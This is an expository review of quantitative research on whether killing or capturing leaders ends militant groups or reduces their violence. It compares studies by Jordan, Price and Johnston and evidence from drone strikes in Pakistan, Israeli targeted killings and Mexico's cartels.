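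Price compared 207 groups. Of the 131 that lost a leader to the state, 93 (71 percent) had ended by 2008. Of the 76 that did not, 44 (58 percent) had ended. Price's text gives a slightly lower total of endings than his table, but using that total would only widen the gap. In Jordan's comparison, groups that lost a leader were less likely to end. Price's rule for including groups may explain some of the difference, since it excludes groups that faded away before any government looked for their leaders.

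These percentages still ignore how long each group lasted, so Price used a Cox model, which has the form

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which groups end at age *t*, among those that have survived that long. The baseline hazard, *h*₀(*t*), is the rate for a group whose *x* values are all zero. Each *x* describes the group or its enemy. For example, *x*₁ is 1 if the group has lost a leader and 0 if it hasn't. The hazard ratio for losing a leader is exp(*β*₁). If this ratio is 4, a group that has lost its leader ends at four times the rate of a similar group of the same age that hasn't.

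To estimate *β*₁, the computer compares each group that ends with every other group that was still active at the same age. If the groups that end have usually lost a leader and the survivors usually haven't, the ratio is well above 1. The baseline cancels out of these comparisons, so Price did not need to know whether groups are most fragile when they are young. He could also use groups that were still active in 2008, because they serve as comparisons up to the age they had reached.

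Price switched *x*₁ from 0 to 1 when a group lost its leader, so a group that lost its leader in its twelfth year counts as undecapitated for the first eleven. This largely removes the bias in the invented example, where the ratio would correctly be 1.

Nobody knows how long the effect of losing a leader lasts, so Price tried assuming that it lasts forever, for two years, or only for the year of the loss. Depending on the assumption, groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end. He controlled for each group's allies, rivals, size, and ideology, and for the type and wealth of the government it was fighting.

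Even with a large hazard ratio, most groups can survive the first years after losing a leader. If a group has a 3 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year, a ratio of 3.6 raises that chance to about 11 percent and a ratio of 6.7 raises it to about 20 percent. Only 40 of Price's 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader. Another 53 ended later, and 38 were still active in 2008.

### How the estimate fades with time

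The Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. Price tested this assumption, and the effect of losing a leader failed the test. He therefore let the ratio change with time:

hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

At the start (*t* = 0), this gives a ratio of exp(2.17), or about 8.8. The ratio falls to exp(1.44), or about 4.2, after ten years and to exp(0.71), or about 2, after twenty. It halves roughly every nine and a half years and would not reach 1, which means no effect, until almost year 30.

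Price writes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years. The likely reason is a wide margin of error, since few groups last that long and the estimate for old groups therefore rests on few endings. If the estimate is a doubling of a group's risk of ending, but the plausible range runs from 0.9 to 4.5 times (limits invented for illustration), the data are also consistent with no effect. Price is therefore right that decapitation "may" have no effect on an old group, but did not find that it has none.

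Price's wording also leaves some doubt about what *t* measures. In one place he treats it as the group's age, writing that killing the leader in the group's first year makes the group 8.8 times more likely to end. Elsewhere he writes that the effect shrinks every year after a decapitation. If *t* is the group's age, governments should strike early, as he advises. But if *t* is the time since the leader's removal, then a group that has survived for ten years after losing its leader is less likely to end because of the loss, and governments have no special reason to strike early. The age reading fits the way a Cox model normally works, and Price uses it in his conclusions.

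### Do dying groups lose their leaders?

The Cox model can compare groups of the same age, but it can't identify which of them were already collapsing and were therefore easier to penetrate. Sometimes the police arrest the leader along with everyone else. The group then ends in the year it lost its leader, and the model attributes the effect of the whole operation to the leader's arrest.

Capable governments create a similar problem because they are better both at catching leaders and at the other things that end groups. Price controls for this with average income per person, which he admits is an imperfect measure. For groups that attacked several countries, he averaged the figures for the top three. For al-Qaeda, this means averaging the United States, Britain and Pakistan, which gives a figure that doesn't represent any of them.

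Price found that a group was 7.2 times more likely to end in the year its leader was killed or captured, 5.8 times in the year it expelled its leader, and 4.7 times in the year its leader resigned. He could not statistically distinguish the three figures. He takes this to mean that governments can hasten a group's end by stirring up quarrels inside it. But groups also expel leaders, and leaders resign, because the group is already doing badly. If those existing problems explain much of the higher risk associated with expulsions and resignations, they may also explain much of the risk associated with killings and captures.

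Price anticipated this objection and looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. A car crash can kill the leader of a thriving group as easily as that of a failing one. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times more likely to end, though a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if these deaths had no effect. Some of the leaders had been ill for years, which gave their groups time to prepare, so a sudden death might do more damage.

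Leaders' natural deaths are the best evidence in the article that leaders matter, though there are few of them. Price mentions 11 such deaths in one place and 16 in another, and none of the groups ended in the same year. If killing a leader multiplies a 3 percent yearly risk by seven, and natural deaths did the same, about two of 11 groups should have ended that year. Even then, there would be about a one in thirteen chance that none did. The large short-term effect of killings and arrests may therefore come partly from everything else the state was doing at the time. Losing a leader probably multiplies the risk by something closer to 2.5 than to 6.7.

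Price's data also include groups that ended without being defeated. He gives the FMLN, a rebel coalition in El Salvador, an end date of 1991 because it signed a peace agreement with the government. Governments may well welcome such an ending even though they did not destroy the group.

### Hits and misses

Johnston dealt with the problem of failing groups by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, a design that the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had used to study assassinations of national leaders. The design depends on luck determining which attempts succeed, and sometimes it does. Agents working for General Pershing poisoned Pancho Villa's coffee during the hunt for him, but Villa reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

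Johnston searched news reports for attempts to remove militant leaders in which someone fired shots, planted a bomb, raided a camp or attacked the leader's unit. He left out rumored plots and operations that the leader escaped before they began. Of 118 attempts, 46 succeeded. Raids and sweeps succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for bombs.

He then grouped the attempts by campaign and year, which gave him 103 observations. In 45 of these campaign-years the government killed or captured a leader, and in 58 every attempt failed. His basic equation is

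*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × SUCCESS + *γX* + *ε*

*Y* is the outcome, such as 1 if the war ended that year and 0 if it did not. SUCCESS is 1 if the government removed a leader that year and 0 if all attempts failed. *X* stands for other factors that might affect the outcome, including the decade and the number of attempts that year, and *ε* is everything the equation leaves out. The number of interest is *β*₁, the difference in the average outcome between years with a successful attempt and years with only failed ones, after adjusting for *X*.

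This difference measures the effect of removing a leader only if *ε* is unrelated to whether the attempt succeeded. If attempts succeed mainly when the insurgents are already losing, *β*₁ will be too high.

Johnston found that a war was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government 32 points more likely to win, in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed. These are very large increases, because across his data only about 9 percent of wars ended in a given year, and the government won in about 5 percent. With his margins of error, the increases range from roughly 12 to 43 points for ending the war and 18 to 46 for winning it.

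The gain in government victories is larger than the gain in endings, even though every victory ends a war. This would make sense if removing a leader also made other endings, such as a settlement or an insurgent victory, about five points less likely, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

### Was it really luck?

To check whether luck decided which attempts succeeded, Johnston compared the successful and failed attempts on six background characteristics: how democratic the country was, its income per person, its population, the size of its army, the height of the terrain and the distance from the capital to the fighting. If success were random, the two groups should look alike. They did on everything except population, where a gap that large would arise by chance 7 percent of the time. One such result is not surprising, because six independent comparisons have almost an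 even chance of producing at least one gap with a probability below 10 percent.

The more important weakness of this test is that none of the six characteristics measures how well the insurgents were doing. An insurgent group's fortunes change more from year to year than a country's terrain or level of democracy. The hits and misses could therefore match on all six characteristics even if every hit had come when the insurgents were about to lose.

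The last name on Johnston's list of successful removals is Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. The army killed him in May 2009, in the final days of an offensive that had already taken nearly all of his territory. His death was a result of the Tigers' defeat, not its cause. Although the campaigns Johnston selected run from 1975 to 2003, this case appears to be in his main estimate. His list has 46 removals, including Prabhakaran's, and two of them hit the same Algerian group in the same year, which leaves the 45 campaign-years he reports.

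A few cases like this would noticeably change the result. A gain of 27 points across 45 campaign-years amounts to about a dozen extra wars ended. If four of those wars were ending anyway, the gain would fall to about 18 points, which is still a large effect.

Some of the cases are also connected. India accounts for 11 of the 46 removals, which may help explain why the countries with successful attempts had larger populations. Seven of those 11 men led Sikh separatist groups in Punjab between 1986 and 1994, and Johnston seems to count each group as a separate campaign. Indian police were fighting all of these groups at once. When the police began to win, several leaders died and several campaigns faded, so the seven cases are not independent tests.

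The news reports may have missed some failed attempts to remove leaders, because governments do not publicize them. Johnston replies that insurgents do, since a leader who survives an assassination attempt can use it as propaganda. He also argues that missing failures would distort the result only if they tended to occur in years when wars were ending, which journalists cover most closely.

### Failed attempts

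Outcomes may differ between successful and failed attempts to remove a leader because success helps the government or because failure hurts it, for instance by killing bystanders and angering their relatives. If the harm from failed attempts explained most of the difference, governments might do better not to try at all.

Johnston therefore added the years in which governments made no attempt, for a total of 932 campaign-years. Because governments don't choose at random when to strike, he used a technique called matching. He used each campaign's known characteristics to estimate how likely an attempt was in a given year, then compared years with similar likelihoods. A successful attempt raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points and the chance of government victory by 29. After a failed attempt, both chances were two or three points lower, a difference too small to distinguish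 from no effect.

He finds little evidence of backlash against failed attempts. He acknowledges that this result is less secure than his main one, because matching can only balance measured characteristics.

Jordan objects that backlash might not show up in these outcomes. A missile that hits the wrong house may give a family a reason for revenge, or the group may learn from the near miss and become harder to catch. Either could take years, but Johnston mostly measured what happened in the same calendar year. If a failed strike in November brings recruits in the spring, that harm would not appear in his data. His finding is good evidence that a failed attempt does not usually make a government lose the war that year.

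### Killing or capture

The same-year rule may also explain why Johnston found that killing a leader raised the chance of the war ending by 38 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by only about 3, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. The result is strange because Guzmán and Öcalan, two of the examples he uses to show that decapitation can work, were captured.

Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled the Shining Path but did not end the war. Johnston's list includes another Shining Path leader whom Peru captured in 1999. Captured leaders can also return to leadership. Foday Sankoh of Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front appears on the list twice, in 1997 and 2000. Xanana Gusmão, the East Timorese resistance leader whom Indonesia captured in 1992, became president of an independent East Timor ten years later.

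The circumstances in which leaders were killed may also matter, because about a third of the attempts took place in combat, and an army that fights its way to an insurgent leader is often already winning, as in Sri Lanka. Price found no reliable difference between killing a leader, capturing him, and capturing and then killing him. Jordan's results agree with Johnston's for top leaders. Because Johnston's design favors killing, his figures are a poor reason to prefer killing to capture, especially when a prisoner can answer questions.

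### The researchers on each other

In her review of the two 2012 articles, Jordan called them two of the most sophisticated works on the subject and praised Johnston for asking what happens when attempts fail. But she objected that his study leaves out most of the years after 2003, when the United States and others removed many leaders without ending their groups. She was not surprised that its result differed from those of terrorism studies, because it covers insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, and so includes different cases. She also complained that he never explains why decapitation works, so a government can't use his averages to choose which group to target.

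The objection about the missing years is strong. Johnston's list includes Zarqawi but not the many leaders that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda's affiliates lost later. Adding them could well reduce the average effect. The objection about insurgencies seems weaker, because Jordan concedes that she has never seen a satisfying account of how insurgents and terrorists differ.

Johnston criticized earlier research in security studies, including Jordan's, for looking only at cases where the state had removed a leader. Such research could not show what would have happened if the leader had stayed. But Jordan did compare her cases with groups that had kept their leaders. Her comparison had problems, and Johnston's wider point, that groups tend to lose their leaders at turning points in a war, fully applies to it.

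Like Price, Johnston thought Jordan's standard for success was too strict, and he wanted to count benefits short of collapse. Jordan never abandoned the two-year question, but she also studied whether losing leaders had at least weakened the Colombian rebels of FARC, the Basque separatists of ETA, and Hamas. She found little sign that it had.

### How all three can be partly right

Jordan's and Price's data are closer than their conclusions. Price reports that 40 groups ended within two years of losing a leader, which is about 30 percent of his 131 decapitated groups but about 20 percent of the 204 leader removals those groups suffered. The second figure is close to Jordan's 17 percent. Jordan's data also include leaders below the top, whose loss should matter less.

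Suppose that a group has a 3 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and that losing a leader multiplies that chance by 3.6, Price's lowest estimate. Within two years, about 20 percent of the groups that lost a leader will end, compared with about 6 percent of the others. Jordan and Price could both describe these groups correctly, Jordan by reporting that removing the leader failed four times out of five and Price by reporting that it more than tripled the risk of a group ending.

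Johnston's results can also be consistent with Price's, because a war can end while the group survives. Johnston counted a campaign as over when violence fell below a minimum level, and a few dozen fighters hiding in the hills may stay below it for years. If they carry out an attack every eighteen months, the group still counts as active in Price's data. That outcome may satisfy a government, but only if its goal is to end the war rather than eliminate the group.

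Jordan claims that decapitation prolongs the life of groups, while Price finds that it shortens their life. Price has the better design on this point because he follows each group year by year and compares it with others of the same age. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts to remove leaders and Price's analysis of leaders who died naturally also suggest that losing a leader damages a group, and the two tests have different weaknesses. Johnston and Price probably both overstate the damage, since groups on the verge of defeat are the easiest to decapitate. Most groups survive the loss for at least two years, as Jordan maintained.

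Johnston warned against expecting a "silver bullet" and thought that removing leaders works best as part of a wider campaign. His method can't show this directly, because it estimates an average across all kinds of campaigns. If the benefit depends on what else the government is doing, a government that kills a leader and does nothing else should expect a benefit of less than 27 points.

### Newer books and data

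Jordan and Price have returned to the question in books but have not come much closer to agreement. In a 2019 book based on more than 200 groups, Price again concludes that losing top leaders significantly shortens a group's life. According to a 2023 NDU Press review of her book, Jordan now accepts that decapitation sometimes works, but thinks it unlikely to have much effect on organizations such as the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hamas.

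More recent data could help test whether the old results still hold. Ligon, Logan and Harms (2025), in *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)*, present a public dataset of 280 terrorist groups and 295 leaders active between 2008 and 2017. The dataset begins in the year Price's data end and covers the rise of the Islamic State. The article does not estimate what happens when a group loses its leader.

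The dataset has barely more than one leader per group, so it is better suited to comparing leaders than to following a group through several of them. Researchers repeating Price's analysis would also need the date each group lost its leader and the date it ended, while those repeating Johnston's would need a record of failed attempts to remove leaders.

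## Does removing leaders reduce violence?

Most groups survive the loss of a leader by at least two years, but removing the leader may still reduce their attacks. Averages over many wars suggest that it does. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Johnston compares successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders and reports that insurgents carried out fewer attacks after the successful ones. Studies of single campaigns disagree more. In Pakistan, researchers looking at the same drone strikes have found both more violence and less.

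The CIA began those strikes in 2004, in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas on the Afghan border. Al-Qaeda sheltered there, as did the Pakistani Taliban, who fight Pakistan's government, and the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban. The CIA carried out only five strikes in 2007, but the pace rose sharply from late 2008 and peaked in 2010.

### After a strike hits a leader

Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared drone strikes that killed a leader with strikes that targeted one but failed to kill him. She read accounts of 443 strikes between 2004 and 2015. Reports called the target a leader in 137 of them, but officials have a reason to exaggerate the rank of people they have just killed. She therefore kept only the 45 strikes aimed at men whom a Stanford University project on militant groups also listed as leaders. Fifteen killed their target. In the other 30, the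 man had left or not yet arrived, was only wounded, or turned up alive after reports of his death.

She then counted the attacks that 13 groups carried out each month. In simplified form, her equation is

ln(attacks + 1) = *β* × HIT + *δ* × TARGETED + group effect + month effect + *ε*

TARGETED is 1 if a strike aimed at the group's leader, and HIT is 1 if it killed him. So *δ* measures the change in attacks after a miss, and *β* measures the additional change after a hit. The group effect accounts for lasting differences between groups. The month effect accounts for changes that affect all groups at once, which matters because the average hit came two years later than the average miss. Rigterink estimated a separate *β* for the month of the strike and for each of the six months before and after it. As a check, the estimates for the earlier months gave no sign that attacks were already rising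 faster in groups about to lose a leader.

Compared with a miss, a hit raised attacks by 48 percent in the second month, 70 percent in the third and 53 percent in the sixth. Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss, so a 70 percent increase is about five more attacks a month. The estimates for the other months were also positive, but chance could explain them. Rigterink found no effect beyond the seventh month, and no change in attacks after a miss.

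The result depends on which attacks Rigterink attributes to al-Qaeda. She includes those by all its branches, for a total of 1,849, of which the branches in Iraq, Yemen, Saudi Arabia and North Africa carried out 1,805. When she counts only attacks by the core organization and its South Asian branch, the effect disappears. She defends the wider count by arguing that al-Qaeda's leaders tried to control the branches, that some branch leaders spent time in the tribal areas, and that the United States meant its strikes to weaken the branches too. She concedes that readers who disagree may have to conclude that hitting leaders does not change the number of attacks.

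There are good reasons to doubt that killing al-Qaeda's leaders released violence they had been holding back. Bin Laden's letters show how little he could restrain the branches. The Iraqi branch ignored him while he was alive, so he was not holding back much violence that his death could release. The extra attacks also took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, while wars in Yemen and Iraq were getting worse. Rigterink tried to account for regional trends, but with only six hits on al-Qaeda leaders, a few badly timed ones could greatly affect the results. Her evidence that killing leaders increased attacks inside Pakistan is weak.

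### Leaders who hold their followers back

Rigterink attributes the rise to the loss of a leader who could restrain his followers. Killing civilians reduces public support for a group, and long-serving leaders are more likely to have learned this. Younger members may want revenge, loot or promotion. An established leader can forbid an attack and punish members who carry it out anyway. His successor starts with less authority and has just seen his predecessor killed after revealing too much about himself. In Shapiro's model, sending an order now carries a greater security risk, so the successor sends fewer. If members wanted more violence than the old leader did, violence will increase.

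*Leadership matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) examined which targets groups attacked after successful and failed strikes on their leaders, both in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both regions, groups that had lost leaders shifted from military targets to civilian ones. Abrahms and Mierau tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that the strikes had empowered lower-level members who were less inclined to spare civilians.

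Abrahms and Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, trace the same process in the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group. They argue it turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s because Israeli pressure on its leaders left low-level members, who already wanted to attack civilians, free to do so. Rigterink cites a study of more than 1,300 American radicals, which found that leaders were less prone to violence than followers.

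Rigterink also points out that Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the militant groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one because of the limits of their data, so they could not separate the effect of a hit from changes over time or differences between groups. Changes over time are a concern because hits became more common over the years.

Her own data do not show a shift toward civilians. Attacks on civilian targets rose after a hit, but more than 99 percent of the attacks in her data count as attacks on civilian targets, so this rise is almost the same as the rise in attacks overall. Attacks on military targets also rose, as did attacks that groups publicly claimed. The rise in claimed attacks looks more like revenge or a show of strength than members disobeying orders.

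Other results fit her explanation better. Unclaimed attacks also increased, which would happen if leaders were disowning their men's attacks. Small groups affiliated with the targeted one were more likely to carry out their first attack three to five months after a hit, which suggests that the parent group was splitting. Militants also fought each other more, though her data include only 40 such incidents. The rise in attacks was largest for al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the two groups she classes as strongly centralized. But the Taliban lost only one leader in her data, and the result for al-Qaeda again depends on its branches.

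Conversely, if the leader is more violent than his followers, removing him should reduce attacks on civilians. Zarqawi is an obvious candidate, though by the time he died many others were fighting the war he had wanted. A government would therefore need to know before a strike whether the target is ordering attacks on civilians or forbidding them.

### Living under drones

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with strikes to weeks without them in the seven districts of the tribal areas from January 2007 to September 2011, a total of 1,729 district-weeks. They argue that the exact week of a strike depends partly on chance. Clouds can hide the target, the only drone nearby may be unarmed, or the official who must approve the strike may be unavailable.

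An average week had 0.88 militant attacks per district, and a week with a drone strike had 0.68. Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that one strike lowered the number of people killed or injured in attacks from 2.77 to 1.73 a week. They warn that this estimate probably overstates what drones could achieve, because it assumes that every additional strike has the same effect. Militants also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of helping the government.

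When a strike killed a senior leader, attacks fell by an additional amount, about one and a half times as large as the drop associated with any strike. This result and Rigterink's do not necessarily conflict, because Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks near the strike in the same week, while Rigterink counted attacks worldwide for half a year. In her data, attacks inside Pakistan also did not rise after a hit, and they fell in the fourth month.

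A quiet week could mean that militants postponed their attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi followed the districts for five more weeks and found neither a clear rebound nor a lasting reduction in violence. They also found no increase within 150 kilometers of the districts hit. But Gartzke and Walsh argue in *The drawbacks of drones* that strikes pushed militants to move their operations to cities. Johnston and Sarbahi's test could have missed a move to Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, which is much more than 150 kilometers away.

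Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, examined the whole US drone program instead of single strikes. They compared parts of the tribal areas where drones were allowed to fly with parts where they weren't, before and after the program began. The program reduced attacks in the affected area by about 9 to 13 a month and casualties by 51 to 86. That area had averaged about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the program, so attacks fell by roughly half and casualties by at least as much.

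The strikes killed too few people to explain a fall that large. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, because militants who expected a missile stopped moving around and telephoning each other. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir draws on interviews with surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, who described desertions and a shortage of men. Leaders and fighters suspected each other of spying for the drones, and this suspicion also made it hard for both organizations to absorb new recruits.

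Drones had this effect only from 2008 (Mir 2018, *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness*). From 2004 to 2007, the United States had few drones over the region and acted slowly on intelligence, and both groups recruited, expanded their bases and made alliances. From 2008 to 2014, it had many more drones, covert help from Pakistani intelligence and the authority to strike quickly, and both groups lost bases and members. In Yemen until 2013, US forces had neither constant surveillance nor a capable partner, and Mir does not think they put the same pressure on militants there.

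It is harder to be sure that drones alone caused the change. The United States and Pakistan did not choose at random where drones could fly, and Pakistan's army was fighting the same militants, including in a major offensive in South Waziristan in 2009. Mir also credits the army with consolidating the drones' gains.

### How both effects can be real

Rigterink compares drone strikes that hit their targets with strikes that missed. The groups in both cases already faced the threat of drones, so her comparison leaves out any effect that fear of drones had on all of them, as she acknowledges. Mir and Moore's comparison includes any such effect.

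Suppose that a group carries out 20 attacks a month when nobody is watching it. When drones arrive, its members stop telephoning and meeting, and attacks fall to 10 a month. Each year a drone kills the leader, discipline slips, and attacks rise to 14 a month for six months before a new leader regains control. Two researchers could study this group, reach opposite conclusions, and both be right. One compares strikes that killed the leader with strikes that missed, finds 14 attacks a month instead of 10, and reports that killing leaders raises violence by 40 percent. The other compares the group's yearly average of 12 attacks a month with the original 20 and reports that the drone program cut violence by 40 percent.

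In this example, the government would do best to keep the drones and spare the leader. That may not work in practice, since militants fear drones because drones kill people, and a leader who knew he was safe could go back to organizing attacks. But striking bomb-makers and trainers instead, a policy none of these studies tests, might keep the group just as frightened without removing the one person who can restrain it.

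### Backlash from civilian deaths

Drone strikes also kill civilians, and critics have long argued that the resulting anger draws in more militants than the strikes kill. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, said he was responding to drone strikes in Pakistan. Johnston and Sarbahi cite surveys that link the strikes' unpopularity to anti-Americanism and to support for militants.

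Researchers have found little sign that drone strikes produce a local wave of recruits. In interviews in Pakistan, the political scientist Aqil Shah found no evidence that strikes significantly affected recruitment, locally or nationally, according to a review of his article by Butt (2019). Mir's interviews with militants suggest the same. Rigterink found that attacks did not rise after strikes that killed civilians, but she gives this result little weight because the trend in attacks was already different before those strikes.

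Airstrikes in Afghanistan may have had different effects from those in Pakistan. Johnston and Sarbahi describe a study by Jason Lyall, who found that insurgents attacked coalition troops more after coalition airstrikes. When he looked at drone strikes alone, he could not distinguish the effect from zero in five of six tests. Insurgents in Afghanistan had foreign soldiers nearby to attack in return, which militants in Pakistan's tribal areas mostly did not.

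Interviews and local counts of attacks would also miss somebody like Shahzad, who lived in Connecticut. A strike that brings the Taliban no recruits in Waziristan can still provoke someone thousands of miles away.

### Israel and the second intifada

The second intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israel, began in September 2000. Palestinian groups sent suicide bombers into Israeli cities, and Israel killed or arrested many of the organizers. In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) studied three years of data in which the bombings increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003.

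They explain the number of bombings by the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. A simple version of the idea is

attacks per month = *k* × *S*

change in *S* = recruits − people killed − people arrested

*S* is the stock of available people and *k* is the number of attacks each one produces in a month. Killing someone lowers *S* by one, but it may also anger others into joining. If each killing brings in *h* new recruits, it changes *S* by *h* − 1, so killings reduce attacks only when *h* is less than 1.

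Suppose the stock is 100 and *k* is 0.05, which gives five attacks a month, and ordinary recruitment balances departures. If Israel arrests ten people and nobody joins in response, the stock falls to 90 and attacks fall to 4.5 a month. If it kills ten people and each death brings in three recruits, the stock rises to 120 and attacks rise to six a month.

According to Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation*, Kaplan and his co-authors found that killings seemed to attract more recruits than the number of terrorists they removed, and recommended capturing people instead. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (2006), by three of the same researchers, used monthly data from 2001 to 2003 and models in which each killing or arrest temporarily changes the rate of bombings. Arrests appeared to lower the rate, while more bombings seemed to follow killings.

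But the timing of Israel's targeted killings was not random. *The Shape of Things to Come*, a working paper by the economists David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, shows that Palestinian deaths, including those in targeted killings, rose after fatal suicide attacks. If Israel kills an organizer during a wave of bombings, the next bombing may be part of the same wave rather than a response to the killing. The effect of arrests is also hard to isolate. Israel arrested thousands of people after its army moved back into West Bank cities in spring 2002, and the soldiers and checkpoints there would have made bombings harder to organize even without the arrests.

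In the published version of their study, Jaeger and Paserman (2009) found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced actual violence. Intended violence, which includes attacks that failed or that Israel stopped, rose when Israel killed a few leaders and fell when it killed more. One explanation is that a few killings anger a group without disabling it. This pattern would help explain why studies of the same conflict disagree, since the result depends on how many killings occurred in the months studied.

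Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the "War on Terror"*, reviews a study by Hafez and Hatfield, which found that targeted killings neither raised nor lowered Palestinian violence between September 2000 and June 2004. Hafez and Hatfield suggested that checkpoints and the barrier Israel was building around the West Bank explained the decline in violence. Carson also describes a study of how investors reacted to 159 Israeli assassination attempts. Israeli share prices rose after the deaths of military leaders and fell after the deaths of senior political leaders. Investors, who had money at stake, evidently thought it mattered a great deal which leaders Israel killed, though investors can be wrong about terrorism.

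The strongest evidence against killings concerns the number of bombings. Hepworth notes that Kaplan and his co-authors did not consider how many people each bombing killed. If inexperienced replacements carried out more bombings but killed fewer people, Israelis could have been safer.

### Effects beyond the group

Al-Qaeda often threatens revenge when it loses a leader. To test whether revenge follows, Hepworth counted attacks by al-Qaeda and allied groups in the two months before and after four deaths: those of Zarqawi and his successor al-Masri in Iraq, bin Laden, and Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher whom a US drone killed in Yemen in September 2011. The groups carried out 152 attacks before the deaths and 153 after. The average number of people killed per attack fell from 4.16 to 3.01, though only one of his two statistical models found a significant drop.

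Hepworth misidentifies al-Awlaki as the head of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. Nasir al-Wuhayshi led the group, and al-Awlaki was its best-known propagandist. More seriously, the data capture little of the violence. The dead leaders' groups account for just 14 attacks before the deaths and 18 after, while Iraq alone had more than a thousand significant attacks a week in the summer Zarqawi died. Hepworth's figures make a large, organized campaign of revenge unlikely, but they are weak evidence about smaller changes.

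Carson examined ten killings of prominent al-Qaeda figures between 2002 and 2012, using data on 9,436 attacks by the wider jihadist movement from 1994 to 2013. Most of the killings made no measurable difference or preceded an increase in attacks. Fisher and Becker (2025), in *Successful for whom*, grouped countries by how their deaths from terrorism changed over time. Deaths rose in many countries after bin Laden was killed, including some where they had been falling.

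Little of this increase can be attributed to the raid in Abbottabad. Syria's civil war began in the spring of 2011 and US troops left Iraq that December, and both events would have helped jihadist groups even if bin Laden had lived. Carson's source, the Global Terrorism Database, also changed how it collected data at about this time, which she acknowledges could explain part of the increase. Still, the evidence undermines the claim that killing bin Laden deterred terrorists elsewhere. *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, a review of research on US strikes, concludes that strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders have not reduced the number of attacks the group carries out worldwide.

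A group that loses its leader can also lose its allies. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter 2022) combines data on alliances between militant groups with data on leaders killed or captured. It finds that a group's alliances were more likely to end after it lost its leader, especially if he had founded the group. The paper gives three reasons: the weakened group has less to offer, its partners fear that they will be next, and the new leader may want a different strategy. Since allied groups tend to be more capable and more lethal, a broken alliance could reduce violence in ways that would not show up in a count of one group's attacks. But losing a leader does not always weaken a group's alliances. Al-Shabaab's union with al-Qaeda became public only after the death of bin Laden, who had resisted it.

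A group's partners may also attack less if they fear being targeted next. Yasutaka Tominaga tested this with Price's data on leaders and attacks from 1970 to 2008. According to PoliSciData's summary, *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, he found that after a state captured one group's leader, other groups carried out fewer attacks, especially if they were allied with that group. Killing a leader had no such effect, despite the summary's title.

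Tominaga attributes this to deterrence, arguing that a capture shows other groups how capable the state is. But a state that can arrest a militant leader usually has police on the ground and informants in several groups, which would reduce attacks even if the capture deterred no one. States often use drones to kill leaders in places where they have neither. Captures and killings may therefore differ in effect partly because they happen in different places.

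### Mexico's cartels

In December 2006 Mexico's government sent the army against the country's drug cartels and began to hunt their leaders. In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Gabriela Calderón and colleagues (2015) studied how homicides changed in municipalities where the state killed or captured a cartel leader. They compared these places with municipalities that had not lost a leader, including combinations of several municipalities weighted to match the earlier homicide rates of the place under study.

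Removing a leader increased drug-related killings, mostly in the first six months. It also increased homicides among the rest of the population, and that effect lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant, one rank down, seemed to increase violence only in places on the main transport routes, where controlling territory is most valuable.

The two effects probably have different causes. When a leader is removed, his deputies fight over the succession and rival cartels try to take his routes, so traffickers kill one another. The later deaths fit the loss-of-control argument. A cartel boss may forbid his gunmen to kidnap and extort local people because those crimes attract police and interfere with trafficking. Once he is gone and the cartel has split, small armed gangs without access to the international drug trade turn to kidnapping and extortion for income.

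Events since then look similar. In July 2024 US agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, after a plane carrying him landed near El Paso, Texas. He said a son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had kidnapped him. That September the Zambada and Guzmán factions went to war in the state of Sinaloa, and well over a thousand people died in the first year. The betrayal may have done as much to start the war as Zambada's absence. The damage was mostly local, since homicides in Mexico as a whole fell in 2025.

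In February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours, the cartel's gunmen were burning vehicles and blocking roads across much of the country. That took coordination, so it looks more like retaliation by a working organization than violence by followers no one controlled. It also differs from a war of succession, which took more than six weeks to break out in Sinaloa.

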